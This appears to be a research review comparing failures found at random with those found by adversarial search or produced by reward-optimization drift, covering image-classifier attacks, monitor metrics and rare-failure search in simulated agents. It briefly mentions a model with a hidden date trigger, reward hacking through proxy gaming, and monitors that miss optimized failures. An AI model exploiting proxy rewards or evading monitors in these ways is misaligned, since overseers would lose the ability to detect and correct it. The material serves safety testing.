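# Do failures found at random resemble failures produced by optimization?

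## Three ways a failure comes about, and three ways to compare them

Safety testers look for situations in which a system, such as a program that labels photographs, a self-driving car, a robot arm or a chatbot, does the wrong thing, so that they find them before they arise in use. They can disturb the system at random until it fails, or search for inputs that make it fail. Other failures arise without a tester, because a system that learns from a score can learn behaviour that earns the score but defeats the purpose of the score. Random failures are often the easiest to produce, so engineers use them as stand-ins for the other two kinds, both to judge how safe a system is and to train the software that monitors it. Whether that works depends on how closely random failures resemble the others.

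Computer security has long distinguished between chance and intent. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify their users over a network. Experts kept finding bugs in well-known examples years after they were published, because a hostile opponent could alter the messages at will. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors and mistakes. Schneier says plenty of critical software can withstand such faults, but considers security a different problem.

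### The failure set

A system's failure set consists of all the inputs or situations in which it does the wrong thing. For image classifiers, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calls the misclassified points in the space of possible images the "error set". Cars and aircraft act over time, so a single input is not enough to describe a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of a specification, such as a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Each member of the failure set is then a sequence of disturbances that ends in a violation. Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other vehicles among the possible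 disturbances.

The system and its specification determine the failure set, regardless of who does the testing, but how large the set looks depends on how it is measured. Ford and colleagues measure how often a randomly corrupted image lands in the set and how often a clean image lies within some small distance of it. Random noise might very rarely land in the set even when the set's nearest point is close to the clean image.

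### Chance, search and drift

Random perturbation finds failures in proportion to their probability, so it seldom finds rare ones. The tester chooses a distribution of disturbances, based on expert knowledge or data, and samples from it without regard to the outcome. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses failures so rare that billions of samples might not contain one. How rare a failure is depends on the distribution as much as on the failure itself. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling inputs from earlier years would never reveal the problem, but it would be widespread in 2032.

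Adversarial search picks inputs because they make the system fail. Corso and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the tester defines a cost function that falls as the system gets closer to failing, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, and an algorithm looks for disturbances that lower it. The failure it finds depends on the cost function. A search for the most likely failure returns one that random testing would probably have eventually found, whereas a search for the most severe failure may return a quite different one. Searches of this type tend to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

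A search can also fail to find anything. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, the people or programs that try to make a model misbehave, as a process that samples inputs from its own distribution. Each attempt then has some probability of success, possibly a tiny one. On this view, search is still sampling, but it is more likely to find failures that the searcher knows how to look for.

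Optimization drift happens with nobody looking for a failure. An agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more of a proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Score and goal may agree well on ordinary behaviour and part company as training goes on. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

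- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some error, and selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. If goal and error are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a behaviour with a proxy score of 4 has a true value of only 2 on average.
- **Extremal.** Very high scores occur under conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what their makers designed them for.
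- **Causal.** Raising the measure does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has the example of a reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on that reward gives longer answers that are no better.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the measure.

The extremal mechanism matters most for a comparison with random testing, because random tests consist mostly of typical cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that typical outputs avoid the problem, and that optimizing too hard leads out of "the realm of the typical".

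Drift does not always end in harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Pushing the measure further does not help the goal in the weak form of the law and harms it in the strong form, which long tails favour. Drift also complicates any comparison, because random tests and searches usually sample the failure set of a finished system, while training changes the policy, and so changes both the failure set and the situations the policy gets into.

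### Two failures, one of them very rare

Best-of-n selection can be a form of either search or drift. It draws n candidates at random, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score measures how badly the system fails, this is an adversarial search. If the score is a proxy reward and the candidates are a policy's own outputs, it is a mild form of drift, in which the distance from the original policy grows only slowly with n.

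Suppose a system has just two kinds of failure. Failure A occurs in 1 of every 1,000 randomly drawn situations, and failure B in 1 of every 10 million. Ten thousand random tests should produce about ten cases of A, with about a 0.1% chance of including a case of B. A tester who kept going would find roughly 10,000 cases of A for each case of B.

Suppose we select the highest-scoring of 10 million candidates. The chance that none of them is a B is (1 − 1/10,000,000) raised to the power 10,000,000, or about 37%, so the pool contains B about 63% of the time. With 30 million candidates, the figure is 95%. The pool of 10 million also contains roughly 10,000 cases of A. If the score ranks B above A, the selection still returns B whenever the pool contains it. If the score ranks A above B, the selection returns A practically every time, even when the pool contains B.

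Garrabrant made the general point in *Optimization Amplifies*. A single draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 less than once in 10,000 tries, but the largest of enough draws almost always does. Garrabrant stresses that this is true of any optimization, hostile or not. Strong selection is also very sensitive to small errors in the score. Among a huge number of random values between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. With only ten values, the two selection rules give nearly the same spread of results. Similarly, a flaw in a proxy reward may have no visible effect under light optimization pressure but determine the outcome under heavy pressure.

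### Monitors and their training data

A monitor is a separate program or model that flags failures of the system it watches. One example is Sentinel, a monitor for robots from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). It checks whether the robot's planned actions change erratically over time, and it uses a model that handles both images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. Its designers concede that some failures may fit neither category.

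Many monitors learn from labelled examples, but examples of failure are scarce. In robotics, according to *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026), a failure can depend on a particular combination of motion, object position and contact, each recording takes a physical run, and the less frequent kinds may remain underrepresented even after many runs. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that robot datasets are also heavily skewed towards successful demonstrations, and that researchers frequently discard the failed ones. Examples of real software bugs are scarce too, so most work on learned bug detectors inserts artificial bugs into correct programs, according to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022).

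The usual remedy is therefore to inject failures by deliberately altering correct examples. *DenseReward* (2026) shifts the point at which a robot arm aims, so that the gripper closes on air, or adds a little random noise to the joints at every step. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) disturbs successful runs, then discards disturbances that have no effect and failures that nobody could identify from the recording. The details of an injected failure may be random, but people choose the types, and filters can remove the cases that are hardest to see, so injected failures are not a plain random sample of the failure set. On-policy failures, which a system produces by itself when it runs, are not filtered in this way.

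A monitor trained on the 10,000 random tests in the example above learns from about ten cases of A and none of B. It may still flag B if B shares a symptom with A, but nothing in its training makes that likely or unlikely.

### How to score a monitor

Most monitors give each case a score for how suspicious it looks. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

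In use, a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use 20 cases to show that precision can change while recall stays the same. With ten bad cases and ten good ones, a detector flags six of the bad and four of the good, so recall and precision are both 60%. With five bad and fifteen good, the same detector flags three of the bad and six of the good, so recall is still 60% but precision drops to 33%.

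The drop gets steeper as failures get rarer. UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* give an example in which 1% of network connections are attacks and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both attacks and harmless connections. Out of 1,000 connections, it flags 9 of the 10 attacks and 99 of the 990 harmless connections, so about 92% of its alarms are false. For this reason, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such detectors. AUROC does not reveal the problem because it does not depend on how common the bad cases are.

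These figures all depend on which failures the test contains. A monitor that catches every A and misses every B has 99.99% recall on failures drawn at random, because only about one in 10,000 of them is a B. Its recall is zero on failures found by a search for B.

### What "resemble" can mean

The claim that random failures resemble optimized ones can mean that both lie in the same region of the input space, that both have the same cause, or that a detector trained on one catches the other. These claims are tested by different kinds of experiment, and confirming one does not confirm the others.

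Comparing failures by region requires a way to measure the distance between inputs. For images, a natural measure is how much the pixels differ. For programs or conversations there is no obvious measure, and the answer may depend on which one a researcher picks. In the example, B could occupy a small pocket in the middle of the inputs that produce A, or it could lie far away from them, and we cannot tell which from the probabilities of A and B.

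Comparing failures by cause means asking which repair would remove each one. Two failures can occur in the same place and have different causes. A robot's gripper may close on empty air because noise shifted its target by a few centimetres, or because it is rewarded whenever the gripper closes. Recordings of the two failures could be identical, but better tolerance of noise would fix only the first. Similarly, in Manheim and Garrabrant's school examples, test scores can stop reflecting learning because a teacher drills pupils in test technique or because the teacher changes the grades.

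One detector may not catch every failure that has the same cause. If a camera misjudges depth, the arm may stop short so that the gripper comes up empty, or reach too far and crack the object before lifting it. A detector that has learned to look for an empty gripper misses the cracked object. A detector can even miss failures in the same region as its training failures if it relies on traces of the injection. When all the failures in the training data come from joint noise, a detector can do well by recognizing the tremor, but it then misses a smooth motion that ends in the same wrong position.

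The same detector can also catch random and optimized failures that differ in both region and cause. A smoke alarm reacts to a burning pan and to an electrical fault, and a detector that checks whether the object is on the floor catches drops whatever their cause. This helps whoever runs the monitor, but it is weak evidence about the cause. An engineer who treats it as strong evidence may fix the random failures and find the optimized ones still there.

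## Image classifiers under random noise and under attack

Image classifiers are well suited to comparing failures by region because the distance between two images is easy to measure. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Researchers disturb the photograph at random by adding Gaussian noise, which changes each number by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They attack the classifier by searching for a small change to the photograph that makes the classifier wrong, and the changed photograph is called an adversarial example. Heavy noise makes a photograph visibly grainy, but people usually cannot tell an adversarial example from the original.

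Ford and colleagues argue that failures under random noise and adversarial examples belong to the same set of failures. In their view, a classifier's error rate in noise is enough to predict roughly how close to the original image attackers will find adversarial examples. Their argument starts with a classifier simple enough to analyze by hand.

### The flat boundary

A linear classifier separates two classes by a flat boundary, like a straight line drawn across a sheet of paper. Take a correctly classified image at distance d from the boundary. Noise moves it in all 3,072 dimensions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary can change the label. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so this movement is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The image crosses the boundary when the movement exceeds d, which happens with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where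 Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues use the example of a classifier with a 1% error rate in noise of σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. That distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, but noise typically moves an image about σ√n in n dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions that is 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions it is only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that a linear classifier's robustness to noise exceeds its robustness to attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

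### Tests on real classifiers

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula might not apply to them. Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, without going beyond a set distance. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples, for which the errors were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so these distances are upper limits.

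They also drew flat slices through image space, each passing through a clean image, an error found with noise and an error found with PGD. In their main examples, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. One slice starts from a picture whose noisy copies typically lie at a distance of about 31 from it. An ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of those copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

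Each slice shows only two of many thousands of dimensions, and some slices are less tidy. In one, the noise error and the PGD error belong to different wrong classes. An attack on the same ImageNet picture that allowed any wrong class found an error at a distance of 0.024, about eight times closer than the poodle error.

Averaging the errors gives better evidence. Ford and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 image that the classifier got wrong in about 1.7% of copies with noise of σ = 0.05, and averaged a large number of those errors. Averaging cancels out noise unrelated to the error and keeps what the errors have in common. Each error was about 2.8 away from the clean image. Their average was only 0.33 away, and the classifier still got the averaged image wrong. The closest error found by PGD was 0.12 away, and the formula gives 0.11. The random errors around this image therefore shared a small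 component that was enough to cause a misclassification without the rest of the noise.

### A bound for any classifier

One version of the formula can be proved from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If noise around an image lands in the failure set with probability μ < 1/2, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound holds for any classifier and any shape of failure set. For a given error rate, a flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance.

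The theorem is about noisy images, however, and the clean image at the center could be unusually safe. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how close real classifiers come to its limit. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD from each copy. All five classifiers were already close to the greatest distance their error rates allow. Making noisy images much safer from attack would therefore require making errors in noise extremely rare. At σ = 0.6, for example, the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ for the distance to exceed 5.

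### Why heavy noise misses what a small attack finds

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, draw a more worrying conclusion from similar geometry. They attacked ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, and succeeded on 94.2% of the images it had classified correctly. They then applied 2,000 random disturbances to each of these vulnerable images, up to ten times the size of the smallest successful attack on that image. The disturbances changed the label at least once for only 2.5% of the images. For networks that distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes, the typical figure was 0.17% with disturbances up to twice the size of the attack, 2.6% with disturbances up to five times its size, and 41% with disturbances up to ten times its size.

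They also prove that a random disturbance of length up to δ crosses a flat boundary at distance ε with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions n grows. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

This does not contradict Ford and colleagues, whose formula gives a 1% error rate only once the noise is √n/2.33 times as long as the distance to the boundary. That is 24 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 times for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Noise ten times as long as the attack looks drastic to a person, but it barely moves the image towards the boundary. If the boundary were flat, noise that long would have changed practically no ImageNet labels, so 2.5% is surprisingly many. Sutton and colleagues searched along a single direction for each image, so their attack may have missed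 closer errors, or the boundaries may curve.

A gap between the classes can make a classifier's weaknesses harder to find with random tests. When Sutton and colleagues constructed two classes that touch, with no margin between typical images and the boundary, random disturbances changed labels at a rate that did not vanish in high dimensions. With a margin, the rate fell towards zero, but attacks still worked.

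### Ordinary mistakes and adversarial ones

Classifiers also fail on unmodified test images. To compare these mistakes with adversarial ones, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, needed to know how hard each image was. They wrote a program that draws squiggly curves and had a network classify whether each curve crosses itself. The program can compute the right answer exactly, and it can change a curve gradually until the right answer changes. The size of that change measures how far the image is from the true boundary between the classes.

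After training on 66 million curves, the network was right on 98.75% of new ones. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases, with about 53% of the misclassified curves lying within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. A PGD attack that changed the pixels too little to be easily visible cut accuracy to 12.86%. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on curves with big, obvious loops, and the curves misclassified under attack were no closer to the true boundary than curves in general.

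Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attack to changing the curve itself, so that it produced only images the program could have drawn. Even the most effective version left accuracy at 94.8%, and they reported that the restriction reduced adversarial errors by more than 90%. The remaining errors tended to be on harder curves. Most of the original attack's success had therefore come from producing images the program could not have drawn.

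This is evidence only that adversarial errors differ from the mistakes a classifier makes on ordinary images. Gaussian noise also takes an image out of the realistic set, and it turned out to be closely related to the attack, because it covered the region that the attack exploited. When Kindermans and Staats added noise to the training images, accuracy under the original pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on hard curves.

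Photographs are a harder case because the training set used here had about 55 times as many images as ImageNet, all correctly labeled. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution and scaled up the attack to match, accuracy after noise training was 88.5%. They do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the space around realistic images grows exponentially.

### How well an attack represents noise

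Attacks differ in the kind of failure they find. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) measures how well an attack's direction represents random noise. The method takes the direction from the clean image to the adversarial example, adds κ times that direction to a random Gaussian vector, and rescales the result to the size of the attack. When κ is zero, the result is random noise, and as κ grows, it approaches the attack. The directional perturbation risk is the share of these perturbations that cause the classifier to mislabel the image.

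Rossolini uses κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point, where D is the number of values in an image. For ImageNet, κ is just under 20. At this value the disturbances are still mostly noise. Their average cosine with the attack's direction is about 0.05, where 1 would mean the same direction. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with each pixel value changing by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

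| Attack | Method | Risk at reference κ | κ needed for 25% risk | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 0.094 | 52 | 92.9% |
| PGD-5 | five steps | 0.026 | 153 | 99.9% |
| PGD-20 | twenty steps | 0.015 | 244 | 100% |
| MI-FGSM | ten steps with momentum | 0.079 | 54 | 99.9% |
| DN | ten steps, averaged over noisy copies | 0.106 | 41 | 99.0% |

FGSM is the weakest attack in the table, but noise around its direction causes errors six times as often as noise around the direction of PGD-20. This suggests that harder optimization finds less representative failures.

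The pattern holds fairly well elsewhere. Rossolini tested four ImageNet models under two limits on the change to any single pixel value and two limits on the total length of the change. FGSM scores above both versions of PGD in all 16 combinations, and PGD-5 scores above PGD-20 in 12 of them. All four exceptions occur at the larger limit on total length, 2.0, probably because of the step size. PGD-5 takes five steps of 0.25 there, so its change can reach a length of only 1.25, while PGD-20 can reach the full limit. On CIFAR-10, FGSM scores highest in all eight combinations, and PGD-5 scores above PGD-20 in six.

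The difference depends on what an attack optimizes for as well as on how strong it is. MI-FGSM succeeds as often as PGD-5 but has three times its risk. DN has the highest risk and still succeeds 99% of the time, although that is less surprising, because Rossolini designed it to find directions around which noise also causes errors. On ViT-B, a network with a different architecture, DN's high risk came with a lower success rate of 78%, against 99.7% for PGD-20. PGD's objective does not reward finding a broad region of failures, so PGD can end up in a narrow one.

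The table also shows the limits of describing the boundary as flat. If it were flat, the first step would point straight at it, further steps would keep the same direction, and FGSM and PGD would have the same risk. PGD's lower risk suggests that its extra steps reach places where the boundary curves. Ford and colleagues looked for the nearest error, while Rossolini's attacks could use their whole allowance, so the nearest errors may fit a flat boundary even if a long search reaches errors that don't.

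Even DN's risk of 0.106 is far below its 99% success rate. Rossolini also tried up to 700,000 purely random disturbances per image, which caused errors in far fewer images than the attacks did, except when the allowed change was large.

### Searching with a few parameters

The gap between random sampling and optimized search is smaller when the disturbance has few parameters. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that locate screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. Their tool, PROBE, adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the picture, described by seven numbers that include its position, size and colour. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the patches that best reduce the network's confidence and accuracy while staying small, then varies them to make new ones. The comparison method drew patches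 at random from the same range. Both methods tried 20,000 patches per image in each run.

| Screw detector | Failures, PROBE | Failures, random | Size of failing patches, PROBE | Size of failing patches, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
| With non-screw objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| With screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

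PROBE caused failures about three to seven times as often as random patches did, with smaller disturbances. A patch is set by only seven numbers, so a random one has a reasonable chance of pushing in a harmful direction, unlike random noise spread over 150,000 pixel values. This may be why the ratio is so modest.

PROBE's patches also worked better than random ones on networks other than the one it had searched. Patches found on the second detector made the first one fail 29.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for random patches, so at least some of the weaknesses PROBE found were not specific to one network. Isaku and colleagues did not compare the types of error that the two methods produce, so their results show that search is more efficient, but not whether it finds a different kind of failure.

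### One failure set, sampled in different places

The findings are consistent if noise and attacks produce failures from very different parts of the same set. In the example with 1% errors, the attack moves the image 0.23 straight towards the boundary. The average noise error moves it about 0.27 in that direction, just past the boundary, and about 5.5 in directions that don't affect the classification. Both failures happen because the boundary is too close to the original image, and moving the boundary farther away would fix both. But the two altered images are still more than 5 apart, and only the noisy one looks grainy.

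Failures under noise and under attack often resemble each other in two of the three senses, sharing a connected region and a cause, but this is little evidence about the third, whether one detector catches both. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a detector of adversarial images on CIFAR images with Gaussian noise. The noise did not trigger the detector, which had an AUROC of 0.99. Attacks evidently leave traces that noise does not. A monitor trained to recognize noisy images could likewise miss attacks, although this experiment did not test one.

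A monitor that relies on the classifier's confidence would have a similar weakness. Rossolini found that when the disturbances were close to plain noise, the images at high risk were mostly ones the classifier was already unsure about. As the disturbances came closer to the attack, confidently classified images began to fail too. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning of failure under noise but much less useful under attack.

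### Training on noise and training on attacks

Protecting an image classifier against random noise only partly protects it against attacks, and vice versa. How much protection carries over depends on the data and the type of disturbance. This suggests that the two kinds of failure do not have exactly the same cause.

The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.7% to 61.6% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

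Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that training on even heavy noise did not significantly reduce vulnerability on CIFAR-10, and that it greatly lowered accuracy. Kindermans and Staats achieved near-complete protection, but this has so far required a vast number of synthetic images.

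Noise can protect a network better when it is patterned on the network's responses to disturbed images. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) recorded how such images changed the activity of an inner layer in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They then added noise with the same pattern to that layer and retrained the later layers. Noise patterned on the network's response to random noise protected it about as well as noise patterned on its response to attacks. Against one strong attack method, accuracy was 69% with the random-noise pattern and 72% with the attack pattern at a mild setting, and 33% and 25% at a severe one. Random noise and attacks thus seem to disturb the inside of this network in similar ways. Patterns taken from most other kinds of image damage gave little or no protection.

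Better accuracy on noisy images doesn't guarantee better accuracy under attack. *DIGN* (2026) adds noise to the input of a network that already has some resistance to attack, and trains small extra modules to handle the noise. The resulting network reached 83.0% accuracy on noisy images and 70.0% under attack. A network trained from scratch on noise and attacks together reached 84.2% on noisy images but only 46.0% under attack.

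Adversarial training makes networks more accurate under some random corruptions and less accurate under others. Ford and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of image corruptions. The table gives the accuracy of three of them, averaged over five levels of severity. It omits the fourth, which was trained on heavier noise.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training (σ = 0.1) |
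|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training both fail on fog and contrast corruptions, which suggests that they affect a network in similar ways. Noise and attacks change many pixels slightly and independently of the scene, whereas fog and lower contrast change the whole picture in a coordinated way.

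Later studies disagree about the overall benefit of adversarial training against corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training can greatly reduce robustness to corruptions, again mainly fog and contrast, and says that this contradicts Ford and colleagues. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training beats training on simple Gaussian noise when the attack size is well chosen. It also found that networks trained on one level of noise can specialize too much in that level. The size of the training attacks may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

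Training a network to withstand one random disturbance does not reliably protect it even against another random one. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks trained further on noisy images barely improved on blurred ones, and vice versa. So when training on noise fails to protect against an attack, the reason may be that the two disturbances differ, as noise and blur do, and not that the attack was optimized.

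*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that errors on corrupted images and errors under attack have separate causes. In its experiment, narrowing a network's bottleneck layer reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 77.2% to 50.2%, while robustness to attack stayed low throughout. The paper infers that attacks exploit something other than a general lack of capacity. But robustness to attack was already low with the widest layer and had little room to fall, so the experiment is weak evidence that the two kinds of error are independent.

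Results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, separate the two kinds of failure more clearly. Ford and colleagues examined a network that adversarial training had made robust to small attacks. Earlier researchers had noticed that it seemed to resist them by thresholding, or treating each pixel as either black or white, so that small changes disappear. But the training also made random failures more common. The network's accuracy in Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When specks replaced random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

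## Simulated cars and humanoids tested at random and by search

A policy that drives a car or balances a robot makes hundreds or thousands of decisions in a row, while an image classifier makes one per picture. Testers therefore run the policy for a whole episode, from a starting situation until it fails or time runs out. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the failures of weak agents to find those of strong agents, which fail so rarely that random testing can miss their failures completely.

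Uesato and colleagues trained five agents on each of two simulated tasks. In the driving task, 12 numbers set the shape of a race track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. In the humanoid task, the policy has to keep a human-like body standing from a different starting pose each time, and a fall is a failure. The poses came from the movements of another trained agent, excluding runs in which that agent fell, so that a good policy could survive every start.

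### Why random testing takes so long

If a policy fails in a small fraction ε of episodes, a tester who runs 1/ε random episodes still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/ε episodes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and showing this by random testing would take at least that many miles.

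Simulated episodes are much easier to run, but failures can still be too rare to find at random. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Training the agent took fewer than 300,000 episodes. Testers usually run far fewer, so they would probably have concluded that this agent never falls.

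### Learning from weaker and noisier agents

A search must identify which starts are dangerous, but an agent that almost never fails provides very few examples to learn from. Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, and the training records already included the starts that led to those failures. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a given start.

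The predictor receives the episode's start and a number for how far training had progressed by then. For the humanoid, it also receives the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Many training algorithms add such noise so that the agent tries new behaviour, and here some copies of the agent acted with none and others with a lot. Uesato and colleagues discarded the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes.

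The method assumes that weak agents fail "in related ways" to the final one. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of start x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. If one agent fails 100 times as often as another, it supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may be badly wrong about h, because h multiplies the score of every start by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged.

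Uesato and colleagues do not expect real agents to fit this formula exactly. They also accept that the method would not be enough if the final agent's failures looked nothing like those of earlier agents. For instance, a driving policy might learn late in training to take bends faster than its predecessors ever did, and crash where they had been safe.

### Running the riskiest of n starts

The search draws n starts at random, scores them all with the predictor, and runs the agent only from the highest-scoring start. It repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. Scoring a start takes far less computation than simulating an episode. The table gives the expected number of episodes to find one failure. The figures are medians across five agents, with ranges in brackets.

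| Task | Random testing | Riskiest of n |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

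This is best-of-n selection on a learned score, so too large an n could have favoured starts that the predictor wrongly scored as dangerous. That did not happen in the range tested. For the humanoid, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure was 173 with n = 1,000, 33 with n = 10,000 and 11 with n = 100,000. For driving, it fell from 23 to 5 and then 3 as n rose from 100 to 10,000.

A simpler method is to rerun the final agent from the starting conditions that made it fail in training, beginning with the most recent. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as using the predictor. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old starting conditions caused a failure, so the tester had to return to random testing. The method also found no failures in the driving task. The driving agents had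 trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that the test could include, and the final agents handled all of those tracks.

An agent can evidently learn to handle starting conditions that once made it fail and still fail under similar ones. The predictor was more useful than the list of old failures because it had learned what dangerous starting conditions have in common.

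The search's starts all came from the same distribution that random testing uses, so enough random testing could have found the same failures. No agent received a reward for causing failures, unlike opponents trained to defeat a game-playing agent. The failures weren't reward hacking either, since crashing and falling reduced the agents' reward. The results are therefore good evidence that the frequent failures of weak and noisy agents resemble the rare failures of a strong one under ordinary conditions. They don't show that either kind resembles the failures a search would find outside those conditions.

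### Estimating the failure rate from a biased search

A search that prefers dangerous starts produces far more failures than the agent would have in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures that the search made more common. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of start x, q(x) is its probability under the search, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure rate after N episodes is

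P̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · cᵢ.

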